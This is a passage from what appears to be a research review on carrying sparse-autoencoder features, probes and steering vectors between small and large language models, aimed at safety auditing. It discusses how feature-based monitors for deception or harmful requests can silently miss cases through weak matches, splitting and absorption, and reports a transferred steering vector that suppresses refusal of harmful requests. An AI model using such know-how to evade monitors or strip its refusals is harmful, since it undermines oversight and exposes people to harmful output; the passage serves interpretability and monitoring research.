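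The fair comparison is again with equally undertrained SAEs on the normal model. Two of those scored 0.38 on average for the same layer, which is well below the Gemma results but clearly better than the randomised model. This supports the view that the shared geometry comes from what the models learned. However, the control covers only one very small model, and the scores are based on the roughly 1% of pairs that passed the filters.

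### What a high SVCCA score leaves open

SVCCA measures only the pairs that researchers give it. Suppose 3,300 of 16,384 features pass the filters and score 0.70. The score would be the same whether the other features had good counterparts that the filters removed or no counterparts at all. A high SVCCA score therefore isn't evidence that most features are shared. Son and colleagues don't report how many pairs their scores describe.

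The SVCCA score also depends heavily on how researchers pair the features. Using the same SAEs for layer 2 of Pythia-70M and layer 3 of Pythia-160M, Lan and colleagues got a score of 0.03 when features could share a partner and 0.35 when they couldn't. They also note that pairs with an average correlation of about 0.6 can have an SVCCA score as low as 0.03, so features can fire together without their decoder vectors being arranged similarly.

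Which layers match best depends on the measure. In the results of Son and colleagues, SVCCA is highest in the middle layers and lower in the early layers (about 0.35) and in layer 39 of the 9B model (about 0.37 on average). After filtering, activation correlations are highest when layer 2 is paired with layer 2, layer 6 with layer 6, and layer 22 of the 2B model with layer 39 of the 9B model. The highest average correlation was 0.74.

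A likely reason is that early layers are close to the input words and late layers are close to the predicted ones, so both probably contain many features for single tokens. Wang and colleagues found that such features have the highest correlations. Two features for the word "the" will fire together in almost any pair of models, wherever their decoder vectors point. Neither of the Gemma studies tested this explanation. The middle layers match best in geometry but not in firing patterns, which matter more for carrying over a detector.

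Both teams also examined features grouped by subject. Lan and colleagues asked GPT-4 for keywords on subjects such as time, nature and emotions, and selected features whose top tokens included one of those keywords. For layer 3 of Pythia-70M and layer 5 of Pythia-160M, 24 emotion features had an SVCCA of 0.83, compared with 0.15 when the same features were paired at random. But the most common keywords among the smaller model's emotion features were "pain" and "free", with four features each, and a feature that fires on "free" may have nothing to do with emotion. The result is therefore good evidence that features for particular words have counterparts in the other model, but much weaker evidence that features for emotion as a concept do.

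The results for countries were less consistent. Country features passed the test in the Pythia models, but between Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B the score was 0.39 with a p-value of 0.07. When Son and colleagues combined features for countries and people in the two Gemma models, the SVCCA was 0.03, below the random average of 0.13. They suggest that the models rarely group these subjects together in training, but they didn't test that. Neither study included safety subjects, so there are no comparable scores for features that respond to deception, jailbreaks or harmful requests.

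### Could a tool built on the 2B model work unchanged on the 9B model?

Son and colleagues conclude that practitioners can build and test interpretability tools on the 2B model "before deploying them unchanged on the 9 B model". Most of these tools can't be deployed unchanged, because a probe, steering vector or SAE built for the 2B model doesn't fit the 9B model's longer activation vectors. Lan and colleagues more cautiously suggest that such tools might transfer through a transformation between the two spaces. A high SVCCA score makes it more plausible that a linear map would work, but researchers still have to fit and test it.

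On a more generous reading, one could keep the tool's logic and replace each feature with its match. For example, a monitor that raises an alarm when a certain 2B feature fires would watch the matching 9B feature instead. The measured correlations are too low to do this without further testing. Before filtering, they averaged 0.60 in the middle layers, with a spread of 0.07 between layer pairs.

Suppose two features are either on or off, and each fires on an equally small share of tokens. Their correlation is then roughly the share of one feature's firings on which the other also fires. At a correlation of 0.6, the new monitor would miss about 40% of the tokens that the old one flagged, and about 40% of the tokens it did flag would be ones that the old one did not flag. Real activations vary in strength, so these figures are approximate, and many pairs will match much better or worse than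 the average. Both are reasons to measure the error rate for each feature.

The gap in the evidence is larger for steering. Son and colleagues compared activations and decoder vectors but didn't ablate or steer any feature in either model, so we can't tell from their results whether the two features in a matched pair have the same causal effect.

The prompts, the search for candidate features and the tests a candidate has to pass could reasonably move from the 2B model to the 9B model unchanged. Reusing this procedure would save work, though much less than reusing a finished tool.

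### A reference point for the correlations

Whether 0.6 is high or low depends on the best score matching could achieve. Wang and colleagues provide the most useful reference, although their Pythia and Mamba models differ in architecture and hardly at all in size. On average, a Pythia feature's best match in Mamba scored 0.74, including the weak matches.

The same search gave higher averages with two easier targets: 0.76 against another Pythia-160M trained from a different random seed, and 0.81 against a second set of SAEs on the same Pythia model. So changing the architecture lowered the average by only 0.02 compared with retraining the same architecture, and even using the same language model didn't bring the average near 1.

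The comparison is more informative feature by feature. Wang and colleagues subtracted each feature's best correlation in the retrained Pythia from its best correlation in Mamba. The difference was close to zero for more than 60% of features and between −0.22 and 0.14 for 90%. A feature with a mediocre match in Mamba therefore usually had a similarly mediocre match in the retrained Pythia, so the change in architecture wasn't the cause.

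The same design would work well for size. Researchers could match Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B, match Gemma-2-2B with a second training run of itself, and take the difference between the two scores. Neither of the Gemma studies includes the second comparison, so we can't tell how much of the shortfall from 1 comes from the difference in size. Comparing their 0.60 with the 0.74 from Pythia and Mamba doesn't tell us either, because the matching methods differed. Wang and colleagues searched all 24 of Mamba's layers and let several features match the same partner, and both choices raise the average. Son and colleagues compared one layer at a time and, in their main analysis, used each feature only once.

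The matches also vary widely around the average of 0.74. More than 30% of the Pythia features had a match above 0.95, so the rest averaged at most 0.65. Features that GPT-4o rated as more complex tended to have lower best correlations. A feature for deceptive reasoning is more complex than one for a suffix, so an auditor should expect its match to be worse than average.

Features with a best correlation below about 0.2 mostly had no clear meaning, again according to GPT-4o. If a feature has no match in the larger model, the first thing to check is whether it means anything in the smaller one. It may be noise from training the SAE, in which case nothing is missing from the larger model.

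### What do larger models have that smaller ones lack?

An auditor also has to worry about features that exist only in the larger model, because a search that starts from the smaller model won't find them. Zeng and colleagues offer some evidence on how many there might be. They counted what they call interpretable features in four instruction-tuned models using their method, ScopeSAE, which trains one SAE for the whole language model and uses, for each token, the layer that matters most to the model's next prediction.

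| Model | Dictionary size | Active features per token | Features counted | Share of dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7,168 | 32 | 433 | 6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16,384 | 64 | 5,319 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28,672 | 128 | 13,229 | 46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32,768 | 128 | 14,022 | 43% |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that larger models "genuinely contain more decomposable factors" because the count grows about 32-fold while the number of parameters grows 16-fold. Their conclusion may be true, but these numbers don't establish it. The 32-fold figure compares a Qwen model with a Llama model, so both family and size change. The count grows only 2.6-fold within the Llama family, where the dictionary doubles in size, and 31-fold within the Qwen family, where the dictionary quadruples. The two larger models have similar counts, so most of the difference in growth between the families comes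 from the very low count for Qwen2.5-0.5B.

The counting rule may partly explain that low count. A feature counts as interpretable if its activation exceeds 15 in at least four contexts, whether or not it has a clear meaning. GPT-4o rated a sample of 100 features for each method, but the ratings don't affect the count. Zeng and colleagues rescale each activation vector so that its length is the square root of its number of entries, which is about 30 for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 64 for Llama-3.1-8B. If the decoder vectors have length 1, a feature with an activation of 15 accounts for about 25% of the vector's squared length in the small model but only about 5% in the large one. The same cut-off is therefore much harder to reach in the small model.

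Even a fair count wouldn't show which concepts are new to the larger model, because the study doesn't match features between models. Ten thousand extra features could represent new concepts or narrower versions of old ones. To tell these apart, researchers would have to look for each of the larger model's features in the smaller model, then examine those with a clear meaning but no good match. Some would fire on only a small part of what a broader feature in the smaller model covers, which would suggest feature splitting. The rest would be candidates for concepts that only the larger model represents.

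### The largest size gap tested

The largest size gap in these matching studies is between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which has about four times as many parameters. The two Pythia models differ by a factor of about 2.3. The models in each pair come from the same family and share a tokenizer, which should make matching easier.

*An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, a LessWrong forum post, compares two models much further apart in size, GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and Gemma-2-9B, which is about 70 times larger. It uses 688 short texts that express the same ideas in different forms, such as a formula and its description in words. In both models, texts on the same topic had more similar feature activations than texts on different topics. The kinds of text that activated many features in one model also tended to activate many in the other, with a rank correlation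 of 0.87.

However, the post doesn't pair individual features, and its results don't imply that such pairs exist. Two models could both group texts by topic using entirely different features. The author has only moderate confidence that the findings apply to other models.

One might hope to cross a large gap in small steps, for instance by matching a 2B feature to a 9B feature and that one to a feature of a still larger model. But correlation doesn't carry over reliably from one step to the next. If the first two features correlate at r and the second and third at s, the correlation between the first and the third can be as low as

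rs − √((1 − r²)(1 − s²))

If features are matched through two steps, each with a similarity of 0.9, the similarity between the first and last features could be as low as 0.62. With two steps at 0.6, it could be as low as −0.28, so the first and last features might have nothing in common. Comparing the first and last models directly is safer, and the Gemma Scope 2 suite already allows this across a hundredfold range of model sizes.

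## How much of the mismatch comes from the autoencoders and not the models?

A small-model feature can lack a match because the larger model doesn't represent the same thing, or because the larger model represents it but its SAE never learned a feature for it. Researchers can measure the SAEs' contribution by training two SAEs on the same language model and matching their features. Any mismatch must then come from the SAEs.

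Wang and colleagues found an average best correlation of 0.74 between Pythia and Mamba features, which is 0.26 short of 1. Two sets of SAEs on the same Pythia model reached 0.81, which is 0.19 short, so about 73% of the shortfall appears without any change of model. Many other studies now examine how far SAEs of one model agree.

### Two SAEs of the same model

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the output of one MLP in Pythia-160M. Both SAEs processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting values. Paulo and Belrose matched the features twice with the Hungarian algorithm, once by encoder weights and once by decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least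 0.7 each time.

Paulo and Belrose trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same model and data with different random seeds, and found that only 42% of the features were shared for Pythia-160M and 30% for Llama 3 8B. They report that smaller models share more, but the Llama SAE also had four times as many features, and wider SAEs shared a smaller fraction of their features even on Pythia-160M alone. The number of features may therefore explain part of the difference between the models.

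Some of the unmatched features are interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well when it fired. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words. Training more SAEs recovers such features only slowly. Among nine SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features still had no match in any of the other eight.

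Two later studies used a looser rule, under which two features match if only their decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three SAEs on Pythia-70M and counted the features that had a match in both of the others.

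| Study | Language model | Features per SAE | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | 75% on average |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | 64% |

Agreement between SAEs evidently depends on the setup, so there is no general ceiling that researchers could apply to a new pair of models. These percentages also can't be compared directly with the average correlation of about 0.6 between the Gemma 2 models, because they are based on similarity between weights, while the correlation is based on activations.

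### What the unstable features are like

Most of the GPT-2 features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features, those that rarely reappeared, fired less often than stable ones (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44%) and responded more to surface details. The word "substring" occurred in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable features, against 11% for stable ones. Removing unstable features from the reconstruction also harmed GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many. The features that one SAE has and another lacks are therefore mostly unimportant to the model, at least on ordinary text.

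The unstable features' decoder vectors differ individually across seeds, but together they span a similar region of activation space. So if a feature has no single counterpart under another seed, a combination of features may still carry the same information. However, the region is large, with roughly 450 to 500 effective dimensions out of GPT-2's 768 by the researchers' measure, so its reappearance is weak evidence about any one feature.

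### More data and different training

As an SAE is trained on more data, its features become more reproducible, but much more slowly than its reconstructions improve. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With a variant of TopK, 2% of features matched the reference by Paulo and Belrose's strict rule after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. By then the reconstructions were nearly as good as the reference's.

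Even these match rates may be higher than SAEs trained from different seeds would produce. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the matched features have the same index in both dictionaries. That would be very unlikely by chance, so the SAEs probably started from the same random values.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that two SAEs will converge on the same features as the data grows, provided that training reaches the best possible solution and only one set of features achieves it. Real training evidently doesn't meet both conditions, since Paulo and Belrose's SAEs shared 42% of their features after training on 8 billion tokens. Paulo and Belrose attribute this to the loss function, which has many local optima where training can end up.

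Changing how SAEs are trained can raise agreement between runs on the same language model, which is further evidence that SAE training causes part of the mismatch. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with an older type of SAE, which penalises the total size of the activations, than with TopK. *Aligned Training* (2026) ties each feature's encoder row to its decoder vector by requiring their dot product to be 1, which leaves training fewer ways to reach different solutions. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) drops the encoder and solves for the best sparse combination separately for each activation vector. It reports substantially better agreement between runs on several language and vision models.

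### Predicting which features will reappear

Training several SAEs on a large model takes a lot of compute, so it would help to know from a single SAE which features are likely to be stable. Lim and colleagues tried to predict stability from six simple statistics. The best predictor was neighbour crowding, a feature's average cosine similarity with the ten nearest decoder vectors in its own dictionary.

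They expected crowded features to be less stable, on the thought that a crowded region leaves training more freedom to choose directions. The result was the opposite: crowded features reappeared more often than isolated ones. Crowding alone ranked a random stable feature above a random unstable one 82% of the time, and all six statistics together did so 87% of the time. (Guessing would give 50%.)

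Stable features and their matches fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had almost no correlation with the original. This suggests that crowded features were not simply being mistaken for their neighbours.

The predictor also carries over to larger models. When Lim and colleagues fitted it on Pythia-70M and applied it to Pythia-410M, it scored 82%, against 83% for a predictor fitted on Pythia-410M. On GPT-2 it scored 77% after they rescaled the statistics using GPT-2's own averages and spreads, but did worse than guessing without the rescaling. An auditor could therefore train several SAEs on a small model, fit the predictor on them, and use it to judge which features to trust in a single SAE trained on a larger model. This transfer is modest because the predictor ranks the larger model's features by reliability but doesn't match them to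 features in the small model.

### Massive activations

In many language models, a few entries of the activation vector take enormous values at a few tokens, often including the first. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that these values can concentrate up to 99.9% of a layer's variance in a single direction.

An SAE can rebuild a direction in a model's activations with one feature that points along it, or with several that point partly along it and whose components in other directions cancel. For example, (2, 0) is the sum of (1, 3) and (1, −3), and also of (1, 5) and (1, −5). TopK does not penalize any of these solutions more than the others, so SAEs trained with different seeds end up with different sets of features.

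These features also look very important, because removing one upsets the cancellation and damages the model's predictions. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features with the largest ablation effects had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. An auditor who chose which features to carry over by ablation effect would pick some of the least reproducible ones.

Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the SAE's output. After this change, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 features in the affected models had a match in another run. Across the whole dictionary, the match rate stayed between 44% and 68%, so massive activations distort the ranking but don't explain most of the instability.

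The problem varies by model, which matters when comparing them. It hardly affected the two Gemma 2 models, where 87% and 92% of the top features recurred under ordinary training. Leaving out the first token cuts the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share remains at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

### Why splitting and absorption lower the scores

Two SAEs can also divide the same information differently. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask trained SAEs of increasing width on the same layer of GPT-2. The narrowest SAE had a feature that fired on weekdays in general, while an SAE with 49,152 features had separate features for Monday, Tuesday and so on. About 65% of a wider SAE's features resembled something in the narrower one, either as the same feature or as a piece of it. The other 35% were new, although the language model had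 not changed. Bussmann and Leask separated the two groups at a cosine similarity of 0.7, a threshold they call somewhat arbitrary. When a larger model comes with a wider SAE, some of its apparently new features may therefore be due to the SAE's width.

A short calculation shows how much splitting lowers a match score. Let z be the activation of a broad feature. Suppose the other dictionary divides the broad feature's tokens among several narrow features, each of which fires exactly as strongly as the broad one would have. Write m for the average of z² over all tokens, which Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, call the feature's energy, and mᵢ for the energy of part i. The product of the two profiles is z² on the tokens of part i and zero elsewhere, so their uncentred cosine is

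c(broad, part i) = mᵢ / √(m · mᵢ) = √(mᵢ/m)

| How the energy is divided | Similarity of each part to the broad feature |
|---|---|
| two equal parts | 0.71 |
| four equal parts | 0.50 |
| ten equal parts | 0.32 |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.84, 0.32, 0.32, 0.32 |

If a broad feature splits into four equal parts, each part has a correlation of only 0.5 with it, although together they reproduce it exactly. A cut-off of 0.7 would reject all four. For sparse features the correlation is nearly the same as the cosine, so a correlation of 0.6 could mean either a loose match or an exact match with a part that holds 36% of the broad feature's energy. Checking where the two features fire can distinguish these cases, because a true part fires only where the broad feature does.

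Absorption has a smaller effect on the score and can do more harm. Suppose a small model has a general feature for requests about weapons. In the larger model's dictionary, a separate feature for nerve agents carries the general content as well, and the general feature falls silent on those requests. If φ is the fraction of the general feature's energy that the specific one absorbs, the two general features have a similarity of

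√(1 − φ)

If nerve agents account for 10% of the energy, the similarity is still 0.95, even though a monitor built on the match would miss every request about nerve agents.

A feature can also stop firing when the text becomes more specific. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) added adjectives to nouns and found that some features active on the noun stopped firing, even when the adjective didn't change what the object was. This is partly unavoidable with a TopK SAE, because any newly active feature has to displace another.

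### Matching a feature to a group

One-to-one matching works poorly when a broad feature in one dictionary is split into several narrower ones in the other. If it is split into four, the broad feature can be matched with only one of them, and the other three must go unmatched or be matched with unrelated features. When the dictionaries have 16,384 and 65,536 features, at least 75% of the larger one goes unmatched whatever the features are, so a low match rate for the larger dictionary is almost no evidence about the models.

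A simple alternative is to collect the features that fire mainly where the broad feature does, add up their activations, and correlate the sum with the broad feature's activation. A perfect split gives a correlation of 1. Since a large enough group could fit almost anything, the researcher should choose the group using one text and score it on another.

Optimal transport, a method for moving one set of weights onto another at the lowest total cost, does this for whole dictionaries at once. Suvorikova and colleagues give every feature a weight, its share of the dictionary's total energy. A table P then records how much of feature j's weight goes to feature k. Each row has to add up to the weight of a feature in one dictionary, and each column to the weight of a feature in the other. Among all such tables, the method looks for the one that minimises

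Σ Pⱼₖ · 2(1 − cⱼₖ)

where cⱼₖ is the uncentred cosine of the two activation profiles. (They add a small penalty that makes the solution unique and easier to compute.)

In the splitting example, a quarter of the broad feature's weight goes to each part, so the table shows that the whole feature has been matched. In the absorption example, 90% goes to the general feature and 10% to the nerve-agent feature, which points the auditor to the gap. Both results assume that no other features compete for the weight. In a full dictionary they all do, and because all the weight must be assigned, even a feature without a counterpart gets partners. The auditor still has to check that these partners are similar enough to it.

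In one example, from a very small model trained on children's stories, two features both responded to words like "mom" and "dad". 99% of the first feature's weight went to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second's weight, so the second evidently covered more. Suvorikova and colleagues tested the method only on SAEs of the same model, with up to 6,144 features. It needs only activations on the same tokens, so it should also work between models, though this has not been tried.

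Some uses of optimal transport don't solve the splitting problem. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) uses it to measure the distance between two features, then matches each feature to the nearest one, so a split feature still gets only one match.

### The case for stable features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, take a more optimistic view. They assume that a model builds each representation from a few items of a large fixed stock, which they call atomic features. From this they prove that a good SAE with too few features for the whole stock will still recover the most common ones, and that a larger SAE will recover those and then some rarer ones. An atomic feature is safe once it is common enough compared with everything the dictionary has no room for:

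pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

Here pᵢ is the share of inputs on which atomic feature i is active, m is the size of the dictionary, T(m) is the sum of pᵢ over all atomic features beyond the m most common, and C is a constant.

To see why, imagine describing a street with a very small vocabulary. You might invent one word for "tree by a sidewalk", but then you would need another for a tree without a sidewalk. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" work better, and they stay useful as the vocabulary grows.

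The experiments fit the theory fairly well. About 70% of the decoder vectors in SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their decoder vectors. Broad features that disappeared through splitting sometimes reappeared in still larger SAEs. When Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use as many active features as the largest ones, the broad features no longer disappeared, which suggests that splitting may largely result from too strict a limit on active features.

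This contradicts the 30% for Llama 3 8B less directly than it seems to. If only common features are stable, a very wide dictionary, whose features are mostly rare, will look less stable than a narrow one. But Peng and colleagues tested two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for purposes such as search. Their results may not hold for models that generate text token by token.

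In those models, frequency is a poor guide to whether an individual feature is stable. In the experiments of Lim and colleagues, it ranked stable features above unstable ones 61% of the time in Pythia-70M and only 49% of the time in GPT-2, which is no better than guessing. Paulo and Belrose found that many unmatched features fired more often than features shared by all nine SAEs. The theory is also less reassuring for safety work than for features in general, since jailbreaks and deception are rare in web text. But in the theory, what counts is how common something is in the SAE's own training data, so researchers could address this by adding more examples of the behaviour they care about.

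### A control for comparisons between models

Researchers who match SAE features between a small and a large model should also report how well features match between SAEs trained on the same model. This requires at least two SAEs per model, trained with different seeds.

| Comparison | What can cause a mismatch |
|---|---|
| small model, two seeds | SAE training |
| large model, two seeds | SAE training |
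| small model, two dictionary sizes | SAE training and dictionary size |
| small model with large model | all of these, and the models |

All comparisons have to use the same text, activation-based score, cut-off and matching rule. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both the average best similarity and the fraction of features above 0.7. Reporting both makes sense here too, because a few excellent matches can raise the average even when most features have none.

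Suppose 60% of the small model's features have a match in a second SAE of the small model, and 50% have one in the large model. The large model may still have some of the unmatched half, because 40% fail to match even when the model stays the same. The 10-point difference is a better estimate of how much mismatch the change of model adds, provided that the dictionaries are the same size.

For an audit, the individual features matter more than these averages. If a feature reappears in several of the small model's SAEs but in none of the large model's, the two models may really differ. We can't infer anything from a feature's absence in the large model's SAEs if it doesn't reappear even in the small model's.

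The first Gemma Scope suite can't supply this control by itself. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that all of the suite's SAEs started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose suspect that this helped Balagansky and colleagues match features across layers. It is unlikely to have helped match the 2B model with the 9B model, because their decoder vectors have different numbers of dimensions. But because the seed is shared, anyone who wants the control has to train at least one more SAE for each model at the layers in question.

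## Can features be carried over without matching two separate dictionaries?

Arbitrary differences between the two SAEs' training runs distort matching scores. Researchers can avoid this by learning a map between the two models' activation spaces and moving the small model's features through it. They can also train one dictionary on several models, so that each feature number refers to the same feature in all of them. Both methods automatically give every feature a counterpart, so the larger model may be assigned a feature for something it doesn't represent.

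### A map between two activation spaces

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, learned maps between smaller and larger models of the same family. Each map is affine, meaning that it multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds a fixed offset. Let x be the small model's activation vector at some token, and y the larger model's vector at the same token. One map goes up and one goes down:

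up(x) = Ux + u

down(y) = Vy + v

Together the two maps are called a stitch. For Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, U turns 2,304 entries into 3,584, and V does the reverse. Training runs both models on the same web text and adjusts the maps to shrink

MSE(up(x), y) + MSE(down(y), x) + α·MSE(down(up(x)), x) + α·MSE(up(down(y)), y)

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the entries of two vectors. The first two terms make each map predict the other model's activations, and the last two make the maps undo each other. Chen and colleagues set α to 1. The loss doesn't involve the models' predictions, so training needs only stored activations and takes little compute.

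They chose a layer in the small model and paired it with the larger model's layer whose activations had the highest SVCCA score with it. To test a stitch, they ran text through the early layers of one model, mapped the resulting activations to the other model's space, and ran them through that model's later layers. The table gives the next-token loss (lower is better).

| Models | Small alone | Larger alone | Small, then larger | Larger, then small |
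|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 Small and Medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2-2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues take these results as evidence that the models share many features. The maps preserve a lot, since the hybrids still predict text. But every hybrid did worse than the small model alone, though the best was only barely worse. The worst result for moving upwards came from the Gemma models, which also have the largest difference in size.

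### Moving an SAE through the map

To use the small model's SAE on the larger model, one can map y down, run the SAE, and map its reconstruction back up. In the notation used for TopK SAEs, this gives

z = TopK(E(Vy + v − b))

ŷ = UDz + Ub + u

This is also an SAE, with encoder matrix EV and decoder matrix UD. A feature with decoder vector d has decoder vector Ud after the move and keeps its number, so feature 4,211 of the moved SAE is the counterpart of feature 4,211 in the original, and no search is needed to match them.

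However, V reduces 3,584 entries to 2,304, so at least 1,280 dimensions of the 9B model's activation space have no effect on any moved feature. If the larger model uses those dimensions for something the small model lacks, the moved SAE can't detect it.

The reconstructions also get much worse. The share of variance that the SAE does not explain rises from 17% to 52% for the Pythia models, from 11% to 39% for GPT-2 and from 21% to 42% for Gemma.

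Chen and colleagues therefore used the moved SAE as a starting point for training a new one. For Pythia-160M, this took 30% to 50% less computation to reach about 90% explained variance than starting from random values. The estimate includes the computation for the stitch, about 1% of a full SAE training run, but not the computation for running the language models to collect activations. It also leaves out training the small model's SAE, which took about two thirds as much computation as training the larger model's, so the saving is this large only for someone who already has the small SAE.

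The saving may shrink in bigger projects. In Chen and colleagues' fitted curves, the error falls more slowly with added computation when training starts from stitched weights than when it starts from random ones. They didn't have enough large runs to show where the advantage would end.

Further training can also change what a feature responds to. Decoder vectors initialized from the stitch rotated less during training than randomly initialized ones, so many features probably kept their meaning, but a researcher would still have to recheck the labels.

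### Moving probes and steering vectors

A linear probe can be carried over in the same way. If a probe uses direction w in the small model, the corresponding direction in the larger model is Vᵀw, because w·(Vy) = (Vᵀw)·y. On eight classification datasets, probes trained on the full activation vectors of Pythia-70M worked about as well on Pythia-160M as probes trained on Pythia-160M itself.

Probes that used only 1 to 50 SAE features did less well when Chen and colleagues moved them unchanged to the larger model, especially on datasets about code and language. Refitting the probes on the same moved features brought their performance close to that of the larger model's own probes. The features still carried the information, but the probes needed different weights and cut-offs in the larger model.

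For steering, Chen and colleagues took the difference between a model's average activation on another language and its average on English. They multiplied this vector by U, rescaled it, and reset the steering strength in the larger model. They then counted how often the 9B model answered English prompts in the target language. These are eight of the 20 languages:

| Target language | 9B model's own vector | Vector moved from the 2B model |
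|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Danish | 65% | 14% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% |
| French | 9% | 69% |
| Portuguese | 9% | 62% |

The last two rows probably show a problem with the 9B model's own vectors, since the 2B model's own French vector worked 83% of the time on the 2B model. Such cases inflate the average. Among the ten languages with a 9B vector that worked at least 20% of the time, only German and Spanish had a moved vector that reached even half that rate.

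Transfer worked better for languages that are common in web text. This makes sense because the loss is an average over tokens. If a direction matters on few tokens, errors in mapping it add little to the loss, so training does little to correct them. Features for rare behaviours such as deception may well be mapped poorly for the same reason.

Steering the instruction-tuned Gemma models to follow formatting instructions also transferred less well. Chen and colleagues suspect that the chat format's special tokens are the cause, because they trained the stitch without special tokens. For safety work, it would be sensible to train the stitch on chats and on examples of the behaviour in question.

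### Which features transfer well

Chen and colleagues compared each feature before and after transferring it between models. In each model, they multiplied the feature's activation at each token by its direct effect on the score of the token that actually came next, then correlated these products between the two models. This measure reflects both when a feature fires and what it directly promotes, but it misses effects that pass through later layers.

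They compared how well structural and semantic features transferred. To tell the two apart, they had a language model rewrite each of a set of sentences five times, keeping the grammar but replacing the content, so that "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become a sentence about cats, dogs and fish. They classed features that fired on every version as structural and the rest as semantic. Structural features mostly transferred well, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or very badly.

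The sorting is rough because the rewrites often kept words such as "But", so a feature for "But" counts as structural. Still, the split among semantic features is a reason for caution, since most features an auditor cares about would be semantic.

Chen and colleagues also transferred a few features with known functions from GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 Medium. Two were entropy features, which have large decoder vectors that point mostly in directions with almost no direct effect on the choice of the next token, and both kept this property. Another feature made an attention head in a later layer attend to the start of the text, which in effect switches the head off. In GPT-2 Medium, it did the same to one head but had the opposite effect on another. A transferred feature can therefore keep its old function and gain a new one, which a test for the old function alone would not detect.

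### The linear representation transferability hypothesis

*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) proposes a general reason why such maps might work. Under this hypothesis, models with the same tokenizer and training data share one universal set of features, and each model stores a projection of it into its own activation space. If both models activate the same features equally strongly, an affine map can turn the small model's activations into the larger model's. The map first recovers the universal representation, then projects it into the larger model's space.

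The recovery step is the weak point because it is exact only if the small model's projection kept everything that the larger model's projection keeps. This seems least likely when the models differ greatly in size.

Bello and colleagues first tested the idea on SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B with 16,384 features each. They looked for the linear map that best turned the 9B model's decoder vectors into the 2B model's, and were left with an error of about 114, well below the error for random matrices. But they paired the features by number, which is arbitrary. Even with unrelated features, a map with 3,584 inputs can fit some of the vectors by chance. If the 2B decoder vectors have length 1, the expected error for unrelated features is

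√(16,384 − 3,584) ≈ 113

so an error of 114 is no evidence of a relationship. The random matrices may have given larger errors simply because their entries were larger.

The steering tests are more informative. Bello and colleagues trained a map from layer 20 of the 2B model to layer 20 of the 9B model on 10 million tokens, and used it to move steering vectors. One vector, meant to stop the model from refusing harmful requests, worked about as well in the 9B model as that model's own vector. Moving a vector from the 9B model to the 2B model also worked. But GPT-4.1 judged only 15 responses at each steering strength, and rated them for harmlessness rather than refusal.

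They also used 13 sets of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as narcissism and whether humans are watching the model. For each question, they measured how much the 9B model preferred one answer over the other, steering once with its own vector and once with the moved one. The average correlation between the two ranged from 0.73 to 0.98. Because the same model answered the same questions both times, the correlation could be high even if steering had little effect, and at a steering strength of zero it would be exactly 1. To show how much the moved vector contributed, the test would need a random vector of the same length for comparison.

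Bello and colleagues also learned a map from the 2B model's SAE feature activations directly to the 9B model's activation vectors. This gives each 2B feature a steering direction in the 9B model, without a 9B SAE. On features for capital letters, dogs and French, it worked better than the map between activation vectors. They leave open whether a model with 100 million parameters could be used to steer one with 70 billion.

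### Crosscoders

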